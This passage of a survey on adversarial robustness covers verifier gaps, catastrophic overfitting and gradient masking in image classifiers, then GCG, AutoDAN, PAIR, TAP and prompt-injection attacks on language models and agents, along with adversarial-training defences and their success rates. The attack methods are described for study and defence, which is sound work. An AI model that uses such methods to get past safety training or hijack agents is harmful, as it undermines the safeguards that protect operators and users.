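| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 41.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 38.0% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 53.5% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

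ERAN left 164 cases undecided across the five networks. BICCOS proved about 134 more cases robust than ERAN had, so ERAN's limits as a verifier accounted for most of the original gap. The other 30 cases remain open, 21 of them on CNN-B-Adv.

A simpler version of BICCOS proved 76.5% of the 200 MNIST images robust, which exactly matches the accuracy under attack, so the attack missed no vulnerable images in that sample. But the sample is too small to rule out rare misses. If the attack missed 1.5% of images in general, a sample of 200 would still contain no misses about one time in 20.

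A large gap between accuracy under attack and proven robustness can come mostly from the verifier. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small adversarially trained MNIST network under a Euclidean budget, which limits the overall length of the change. The network was 98.5% accurate under PGD. β-CROWN, an older verifier, proved only 2.5% of the images robust, while the new verifier proved 96.5%, so nearly all of the original 96-point gap came from β-CROWN.

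That verifier was loose partly because it enclosed round regions in boxes. In 784 dimensions, the corners of a box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the verifier had to allow for many impossible combinations of values. The new verifier, which keeps more of the round shape, also gave better bounds on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but larger gaps remained between the accuracy it proved and the accuracy under attack. On one network, accuracy was 63.5% under PGD and the new verifier proved 49%, up from 12.5% with β-CROWN. On the other, the bounds were 53% and 42%.

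Choosing better splits has helped less. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that simulates two levels of splits before choosing one. This cut the average time on solved problems by 22% for the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv and by 16% for CNN-B-Adv, but the verifier solved the same number of problems as before, 141 and 93 of the 200. Solved problems took about 10 seconds on average, while the time limits were 200 and 450 seconds, so most problems seem to be either fairly easy or much too hard to solve within the limit.

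### Searching on-off patterns instead of pixels

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested directly whether the unsettled images were vulnerable. Its attack uses branch and bound to search the on-off patterns of the network's ReLUs instead of following gradients through pixel values. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) had already proposed searching a network's linear regions, but Zhang and colleagues also used a verifier to guide the search.

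Their attack splits on eight units at a time, which gives 256 subproblems. The verifier discards those it can prove safe. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising of the rest, generally those with the worst bounds, for an adversarial image. Meanwhile, a second search starts from near misses found by PGD and other attacks. It keeps the on-off settings that the near misses share and lets the solver change the others.

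Zhang and colleagues first attacked all 10,000 test images with two kinds of multi-targeted PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and with AutoAttack. They then ran a verifier on the images that withstood these attacks, and ran their new attack for up to an hour on each image that remained undecided. The table shows the results for five networks. Four were trained with adversarial training alone, and the fifth, a CIFAR-10 network, was trained with a mixture of adversarial and certified losses. The budgets match those in the BICCOS tests.

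| Network | Proved robust | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Undecided images | New failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 81.71% | 82.18% | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 67.46% | 73.62% | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 47.48% | 48.99% | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 49.65% | 52.30% | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 44.35% | 53.49% | 914 | 6 |

The new attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.32 points. On MNIST A, which resembles a smaller version of Mądry and colleagues' network, the exact worst-case accuracy must lie between 81.71% and 81.98%. The earlier attacks therefore overestimated worst-case accuracy by 0.20 to 0.47 points. They missed adversarial examples for at least 20 of this network's 47 undecided images, so the verifier's limitations don't explain all 47.

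On the CIFAR-10 networks, the new attack found adversarial versions of only 10 of 1,330 undecided images. This suggests that most of the gap there comes from the verifier, but doesn't prove it, because the new attack can also miss adversarial images. A full search of the on-off patterns would settle every case, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run one because it would take too long.

On MNIST B, the search guided only by the verifier found 6 new failures, and adding the search around near misses raised this to 31. Running more PGD from the same near misses hadn't helped. PGD had apparently often come close to an adversarial image and then stalled where following the gradient no longer worked.

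Other attacks rarely found these failures. Square Attack, run with more queries and restarts than AutoAttack uses, succeeded on 4 of the undecided images for MNIST A and 3 for MNIST B. A version of AutoAttack run with more compute succeeded on 2 for MNIST A and none for MNIST B. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the branch-and-bound attack found 26 new failures among 1,207 undecided images, more than on any of the three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks.

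### From small networks to large ones

This evidence supports the view that strong attacks on small adversarially trained networks level off because few failures are left to find. It also confirms that attacks stall, since even 500 restarts failed on some images for which another search found an adversarial example. But the known misses after such strong attacks amount to a fraction of a percentage point, while the gap between weak and strong attacks is several points.

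The evidence against gradient masking is stronger when fewer images remain undecided. On MNIST A, masking can hide at most about half a percentage point of failures from the combined attacks. On MNIST B, 584 images are still undecided after the branch-and-bound attack, so masking could hide up to 5.8 percentage points of failures. That attack found few failures, which makes a large number of hidden ones less likely but doesn't rule it out.

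These results may not carry over to the networks researchers usually test. CIFAR-10 networks C, D and E have only 6,244 ReLU units each, and their clean accuracies are between 66% and 74%, well below that of Mądry and colleagues' wide network. These tests also used a budget of 2, a quarter of the usual one. A larger budget makes more units uncertain for the verifier, and it may also give PGD more places to stall, as it seemed to on the certified MNIST networks.

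Size alone doesn't prevent verification. At a budget of 8, Tjeng and colleagues settled all but 0.31% of the test images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, averaging about 15 seconds per image. Certified training had left only about 1,900 of the units uncertain. But the network got 73% of clean images wrong, so its results are weak evidence about accurate networks trained with PGD.

More recent verifiers can handle competition networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, but BICCOS still left 21.5% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 8.5% of the Tiny ImageNet problems undecided. Zhang and colleagues intended their attack for networks that verifiers can handle, not for large vision models. For large vision models, a failed proof is weak evidence that attacks are missing adversarial examples, because even on small networks, verifiers have failed to prove robustness for thousands of images that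 later proofs showed to be robust.

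## When adversarial training itself produces gradient masking

Adversarial training can make a network robust or only make it harder to attack, and a small change in the training settings can determine which happens. Researchers have documented gradient masking in networks trained on one-step attacks, in ImageNet networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and in networks trained with TRADES. A test that detects masking in one of these cases can miss it in another.

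### How one-step training collapses

Training on FGSM inputs takes two gradient computations per weight update, compared with eight for 7-step PGD. It often works for a while, but then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, although the network still resists FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

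The same CIFAR-10 network was trained several times with a perturbation budget of 8, changing only the starting point and step size of the one-step attack used in training. Each trained network was then attacked with 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean images | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Alteration from the previous batch | 8 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
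| Random point | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly varies, so you can't tell from it which two networks failed. Stopping training before the collapse partly fixed both failed settings. It raised their accuracy under PGD to about 39% and 40%, but their clean accuracy was only 71%.

One-step training can also produce robustness that a verifier confirms. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3, one on FGSM with a random start and one on 40-step PGD. They checked both with Tjeng and colleagues' exact method at a budget of 0.1, because verification at 0.3 would have taken too long. The verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Their accuracies under PGD were 97.5% and 97.7%, so the attack overestimated robustness by at most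 one percentage point.

### What changes inside the network

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, by Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, follows one collapse on CIFAR-10. For about the first 20 epochs (passes through the training data), FGSM was nearly as good an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

They also measured gradient alignment, which is the cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It is 1 if the loss is linear and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Around epoch 23, all three measures changed within a single epoch:

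| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The training loss depends only on the one point in the box that FGSM reaches. A network can lower that loss by becoming robust throughout the box, or by curving the loss surface so sharply that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless corner. After the collapse, the training attack does no damage, so the network is in effect training on clean images. The other corners of the box, where PGD finds its adversarial images, no longer affect the training.

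In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan found that along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters. Because the loss differs so little, minimizing it does almost nothing to move the model back to the robust weights.

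Two papers describe the collapse differently, though both accounts are compatible with a bent loss surface. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a particular trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets features that several classes share.

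### A collapse caused by one filter

Shallow networks can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM and a budget of 10. Each filter applies the same weights to every small patch of the image and passes the weighted sums to ReLU units.

After the collapse, one of the four had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and greatly amplifies fine noise. On a clean image, its results were mostly negative, so most of its ReLU units were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on. For a network with one filter, and with every patch given equal weight, the gradient alignment is

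(patches on in both images) / √(patches on in the clean image × patches on in the noisy image)

Suppose that of 100 patches, 4 are on in the clean image, 50 are on in the noisy image, and 2 are on in both. The alignment is then 2/√200, or about 0.14. The gradient at the clean image is a poor guide because it reflects only 4 patches, and a small change to the image can turn on dozens of others.

Setting this one filter to zero raised the trained network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't identify specific filters responsible in deep networks, so the cause there may be more spread out.

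### Why random starts only delay the collapse

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because the network then trains on alterations from the whole box, not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running 10-step PGD during training and moving every resulting alteration to a corner. The network's accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training on alterations from inside the box isn't essential.

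They argue instead that a random start makes the alteration shorter, because many pixels end up short of the edge. The gradient's prediction is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a budget of 8, a random start followed by a step of 10 produces alterations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7. Training with that plain step gave 45.4% accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start. (Both figures rely on stopping the training early.)

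Random starts don't remove the problem. In the same experiments, they raised the largest perturbation budget that FGSM training could handle from 6 to 9, but accuracy was zero at 10. The collapse can also return with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Adding a second attack step doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Qin and colleagues' network trained with two steps had no robustness at a budget of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, using a different training schedule, trained a robust network with two steps at the same budget, but their two-step training also failed at larger budgets.

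### Preventing the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to the training loss:

λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random change within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike Qin and colleagues' linearity penalty, this one doesn't require a search for the worst point. GradAlign prevented the collapse at every CIFAR-10 budget tested, up to 32. But it has to differentiate a gradient, which made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

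The extra training time has limited GradAlign's usefulness. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after 94 minutes of training. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the single step, reached 47.8% in 32 minutes. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than the multi-step PGD training it was meant to replace.

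Pan instead repairs the weights after a collapse begins. At the end of each epoch, the method measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images. If that accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four did with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.5%.

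Four runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

### Clean images and attack steps on ImageNet

In experiments on ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) found that training on multi-step attacks can also fail. The experiments used 152-layer networks, a perturbation budget of 16 and attacks aimed at a random wrong class. Some networks trained only on altered images, and others on both clean and altered images.

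Their explanation involves batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch. They therefore also trained networks that kept separate statistics for clean and altered images. The table shows accuracy under a 2,000-step attack by the number of attack steps used in training.

| Training | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps | 5 steps |
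|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images only | 39.2% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Clean and altered | 20.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Clean and altered, logit pairing | 23.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Clean and altered, separate statistics | 38.3% | 34.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Clean and altered, separate statistics, logit pairing | 35.3% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 32.9% |

Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered robustness by 3.3 points when the model trained only on altered images. The same cut removed nearly all robustness when the model trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered images and used ordinary batch normalization.

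A short attack would have missed this. The logit-pairing network trained with 10-step attacks was 47.3% accurate against a 10-step attack but only 3.3% accurate against a 2,000-step one. For the network trained with 30 steps, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 23.0%. Xie and Yuille trained six other logit-pairing networks with 10-step attacks, varying settings such as the optimizer and learning rate. These were 38% to 50% accurate at 10 steps and at most 3% accurate at 2,000. Even after 30-step training, the networks that shared statistics between clean and altered images kept losing accuracy as the test attack grew longer.

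Clean and altered images produce clearly different means and variances inside the network, and Xie and Yuille think a single set of statistics can't fit both. Keeping separate statistics for each kind of image restored most of the robustness, which supports this view. Replacing batch normalization with group normalization, which rescales each image on its own, also restored most of it. The group-normalized network, trained on both kinds of image, had 39.5% accuracy after 500 attack steps and 39.0% after 2,000. Clean images are therefore harmless in themselves, though the experiments don't show how mixed statistics slow an attack down.

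The problem seems to occur only when both the dataset and the budget are large. It did not appear on ImageNet with a budget of 8. Xie and Yuille also cite earlier work in which mixed training produced robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

### Masking in TRADES

TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stable predictions, uses the training loss

L(x) + β · max over |δ| ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

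Here f is the list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. β weights this second term. Like logit pairing, the method compares the network's outputs on two images instead of comparing its output on the altered image with the true label.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that two runs with identical settings could differ greatly in robustness because of the random seed alone. These are two of their CIFAR-100 networks, both trained with 10-step attacks and a budget of 8:

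| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Under 10-step PGD, the unstable network looks more robust than the regular one. Under AutoAttack, it is about half as robust.

To count such cases, Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under 10-step PGD than under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, the results depended strongly on the settings:

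| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These runs used a learning rate of 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 removed the problem for β = 3 with a batch size of 128, but not for β = 1. With a batch size of 256, only 1 of 18 runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with 5 of 9 on Tiny ImageNet.

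The way Li and colleagues chose the final network probably increased these counts. From each run, they kept the version with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images. Masking raises that accuracy, so they could have selected a masked network even from a run where masking occurred during only part of training.

They blame the divergence term. The training attack is designed to increase the divergence, and training then reduces it. A network can achieve this reduction by making the difference hard for that attack to find. In some epochs of an unstable run, accuracy was higher on attacked training images than on clean ones. When the instability began, the weight gradient of the divergence term spiked while that of the classification term stayed steady. These results fit their explanation, but it doesn't account for why masking is more common when the divergence term has less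 weight.

Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. Clean training accuracy dipped slightly, and the attack began to converge again. Li and colleagues suspect that a difficult batch caused an unusually large weight change. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also describes a network trained with one-step FGSM that collapsed several times but recovered each time because the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches.

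Li and colleagues' remedy imitates this recovery. After each epoch, they compute FOSC, a gradient-based estimate of how much further an attack could raise the loss. If it exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the next ten batches. On seeds that had been unstable, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, the same as in regular runs. The gap between 10-step PGD and AutoAttack shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5. They also don't keep any version of the network with a high FOSC, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that rule alone.

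### What the tests for masking can miss

Carlini and colleagues provide a checklist for evaluating defences but call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would pass every check, and they note that Mądry and colleagues, who proposed one of the strongest defences then known, didn't meet all of them in their evaluation.

Xie and Yuille exposed the weakness of the ImageNet networks only by running attacks for far more than 10 steps. Very short attacks can make a vulnerable network look robust. During one collapse, Pan saw accuracy under 3-step PGD rise to 86% while 10-step PGD defeated the network.

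Accuracy can also level off as an attack gets longer, even when a stronger attack would lower it further. Pan and Yao tested SSAT, a one-step training method designed to avoid catastrophic overfitting, on CIFAR-10. Going from 10 steps of PGD to 50 lowered its accuracy only from 52.4% to 51.5%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 38.3%. For PGD training with averaged weights, accuracy under 50-step PGD and AutoAttack differed by only 3.7 points. Some of SSAT's larger gap may come from AutoAttack's better choice of target class rather than from masking.

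Increasing the budget tests whether the attack works at all. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must give them all the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it is right on only a tenth of them. If accuracy stays well above that level, the attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack should always succeed when there is no limit on the changes. But a network can pass both tests and still have masked gradients at a budget of 8, because larger changes offer many more ways to fool it.

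Gradient-free attacks should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail, since the gradient is extra information. Square Attack's success on the unstable TRADES network was therefore a clear warning of gradient masking. At least 8% of the test images withstood Auto-PGD with DLR but failed under another attack in AutoAttack. A small lead over a weak gradient attack means little, since Square Attack did slightly better than 10-step PGD even on the regular TRADES network. Gradient-free attacks can also miss failures. Carlini and colleagues warn that they do badly on randomized networks, and SPSA missed most of the failures in Mosbach and colleagues' logit-squeezing network on MNIST.

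FOSC can reveal masking that PGD accuracy misses. In Li and colleagues' unstable run, FOSC rose sharply within an epoch while accuracy under 10-step PGD barely changed. But a low FOSC doesn't rule out masking, because FOSC can also be low when gradients have vanished or the attack has reached a low peak in the loss. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a constant changes FOSC without changing any prediction, so no single threshold works for every network.

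Curves recorded during an attack are hard to interpret on their own. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the two Fashion-MNIST networks had similar loss curves at a budget of 0.1, and a gap of almost 60 points in accuracy appeared only at a budget of 0.2. The study also shows that poorly aligned gradients don't prove masking. At the first step of the attack, the more robust network, trained with a budget of 0.2, had an average cosine similarity of 0.20 between successive gradients, compared with 0.76 for the one trained with 0.1. The study used only PGD, so its accuracies could also reflect some masking.

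Carlini and colleagues also advise against testing only with the attack used in training. The TRADES results suggest that choosing the final network by its accuracy under PGD has a similar weakness. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept high accuracy under 10-step PGD on the held-out images even though it had lost its robustness on the test images.

The random seed can decide the outcome, so a good result for one network doesn't guarantee a good result for another trained with identical settings. Pan and Yao trained three CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty based on the linearity measure ELLE. Their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures are consistent with two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. The mean and standard deviation under 50-step PGD suggest that the third network still scored about 37% against that attack.

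## Whether language models show the same plateau

Attacks on adversarially trained language models have not shown the clear plateau seen on CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the main study of attacker compute, the success rate kept rising smoothly as attacks grew longer, although even the longest attacks were fairly short. Chat models are also harder to assess, because a model can resist the attack used in its training almost completely and still fail against another kind.

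### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. The standard gradient attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a short run of tokens to the text, usually as a suffix. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on a random sample of them and keeps the best. The gradient only roughly predicts which replacements will work, and most of the computation goes into testing candidates.

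Convergence is hard to check when an attack searches over tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has about 10⁴⁷ possible versions, and about 500,000 of them differ from the current one in a single token. Confirming that no single replacement helps would mean trying all 500,000, but a GCG run that tries 128 candidates in each of 128 steps tests only about 16,000 in total. GCG also samples its candidates at random, so it doesn't settle into the fixed cycles that prove a PGD run is finished.

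Attacks on chat models also face looser limits. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts image attacks, which make small changes that preserve the meaning, with attacks on chat models, which may use any text. An attack on a chat model succeeds if the model carries out a harmful request, however the attacker words it. PGD may level off because few failures remain within the allowed range of image changes, whereas an attack on a chat model may level off after exhausting only one way of wording the request.

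The grader that judges whether each response is harmful is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. The main HarmBench grader agreed with human judgements 93.2% of the time. Most evaluations count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of its responses, so a false success becomes more likely with each attempt. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, 100 harmless responses would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Measured success could then rise with attacker compute even if the model never produced anything harmful.

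*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for the grader's false positives considerably lowered the success rates of several attacks. In one comparison, an attack that draws many samples fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. An attack on an image classifier can only underestimate the number of failures, but an attack scored by a fallible grader can also overestimate it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of adversarial machine learning, argues that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

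### Training on text and on internal representations

Discrete adversarial training attacks the text itself. A full GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took Mazeika and colleagues 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU, which is too slow to repeat for every training example. Their method, R2D2, instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests. Each training step takes eight of them, improves their suffixes with five GCG steps against the current model, and then adjusts the model's weights. If x is the attacked request, t the response the attacker wants and p the model's probability, the adjustment lowers

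−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(refusal | x)

plus an ordinary training loss that keeps the model useful. The first term makes the attacker's target response less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The 500 training steps took 128 GPU-hours. Running GCG from scratch each time would have meant 4,000 attacks and about 1,300 GPU-hours.

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens. Before processing a token, a language model converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced CAT, which alters the embeddings directly, much as PGD alters pixels. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses PGD to alter activations deeper in the network, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the changes. These methods need less compute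 than searching over tokens, but most altered embeddings match no real text, so it isn't obvious that resisting them helps against text attacks.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves a bound on the error of a simplified, linear version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, under attacks on the original input. Allowing larger perturbations in the embeddings during training lowers this bound.

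*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the perturbation budget for its continuous training to infinity, so only the number of steps limits the attack. A longer attack can therefore move further from the original text, whereas an image attack with a fixed budget must stay within the same distance of the original image however many steps it takes.

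### How attack success grows with compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided most of these problems by turning language models into classifiers, for example to recognize spam. An attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label, so they needed no grader. In their main tests, GCG could add only ten tokens to the end of the text. They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. In each training round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked texts. They strengthened the training attack from about 8 GCG steps to 64 over the rounds.

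Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, a GCG attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute per email succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

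Longer attacks still did better against the trained models. Success rose smoothly with attack compute up to the maximum of 128 steps, in both model families, and Howe and colleagues report no plateau. For models without adversarial training, they fitted curves of the form

s / (1 − s) = k · Cᵃ

where s is the success rate, C is the attack compute, and k and a are constants. The left side is the odds of success. The exponent varied with the task and the model, but suppose it is 0.5. Quadrupling the compute then doubles the odds, so success goes from 5% to 9.5%, and another quadrupling takes it to 17%. A curve like this levels off only near 100%, whereas the CIFAR-10 curves level off while many images still resist.

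The smooth rise doesn't rule out a plateau at a few thousand steps, however, because the tests cover a short range. GCG replaces one token per step, so it needs at least ten steps to replace every token in a ten-token suffix, and 128 steps is less than four doublings beyond that. PGD on ImageNet also kept improving after 100 steps before its curve flattened.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) plots success against the attacker's total arithmetic operations for ten chat models. Most had ordinary safety training, and none had the adversarial training described here. To reach 50% success, GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Much of that increase arises because each step takes more compute on a model 14 times larger. The attacks stopped after ten steps, which is enough to replace only half of the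 20-token suffix, so these curves can't show where GCG levels off.

In the more recent *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker many more attempts. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to try to take over an AI agent that reads it. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on strong injections found by a search of up to 240 attempts, then tested it with a different attack that had 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained on injections from a fixed template.

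The highest success rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3% for Chen and colleagues' new model and 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Stronger training attacks explain only part of this difference, because they also changed the training loss, and that change alone cut success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. A low success rate after 800 attempts is good evidence of robustness to that attack, but a single figure doesn't show whether the rate was still rising.

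### The cost of more training and more attack

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs per input to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker's compute had to grow proportionally less than the defender's. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker could offset a fourfold increase in training compute by doubling the compute used on each input. The slopes were even lower when the attacker switched to a different method or put the tokens elsewhere in the text.

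A slope compares growth rates, not total compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every input. By HarmBench's figures, R2D2 training used as much compute as about 380 full GCG attacks. A defender who faces thousands of attacks might therefore find more training worthwhile even with a slope below 1.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much compute for adversarial training. It would need ten times as much for pretraining, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount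 of text.

Howe and colleagues likewise found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and suggested that attacks on large enough models might eventually need more compute than defence. They extrapolated this from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters. Training also varied with model size, from 60 rounds for the smallest models to 5 for the largest, so Canale's exponent may partly reflect that difference.

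Suffix length is the nearest equivalent of the perturbation budget, and the way it scales may favour the defender. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues that training on suffixes of a length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M, so if an attacker quadruples the suffix length, the defender only has to double the training length. The proof covers only linear transformers, but in experiments on real language models, attack success rose with the predicted ratio, √(test length) / training length.

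### Robustness that fails against other attacks

Of these studies, HarmBench comes closest to showing a plateau. Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG for increasing numbers of steps against their R2D2 model and against Zephyr, a similar model without adversarial training. Against R2D2, GCG never made its target response likely and its success rate stayed low, but other attacks succeeded far more often. The table shows success rates on 200 harmful requests.

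| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffixes made for other models | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR, rewording by a language model | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP, rewording along several branches | 83.0% | 76.5% |

The model resists the gradient attack used in training but fails against rewording attacks, which need no gradients. This suggests gradient masking, but rewording attacks also search a different set of texts, so they may succeed where no suffix would. Stronger evidence of masking would be if suffixes made on other models worked where a direct attack failed, as transferred attacks did against thermometer encoding. Here the transferred suffixes also failed completely, which weakens the case for masking but doesn't rule out suffixes that only a different search would find.

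The attack objective may also explain part of the plateau. GCG optimizes a prompt to produce one particular response, and R2D2 trains the model to make that response unlikely. The model might still carry out the request with different wording, which GCG's objective would not reward. In that case, more steps wouldn't help, because GCG would still be optimizing for the response the model was trained to avoid.

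Howe and colleagues' results are further evidence against simple masking. Their classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix without using gradients. The training helped much less when the attacker put the tokens in positions not used in training. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text, but no model of any size reliably resisted tokens at the start.

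*MixAT* (2025) compared several training methods on Zephyr with seven kinds of test, including unaltered harmful requests. Its "any attack" score counts a request as broken if any of the seven succeeds, much as AutoAttack does for images. The PAP attack rewords requests to make them more persuasive. The last two columns show how many harmless requests from a separate test the model answered and the estimated cost of training it.

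| Training | GCG | PAP | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
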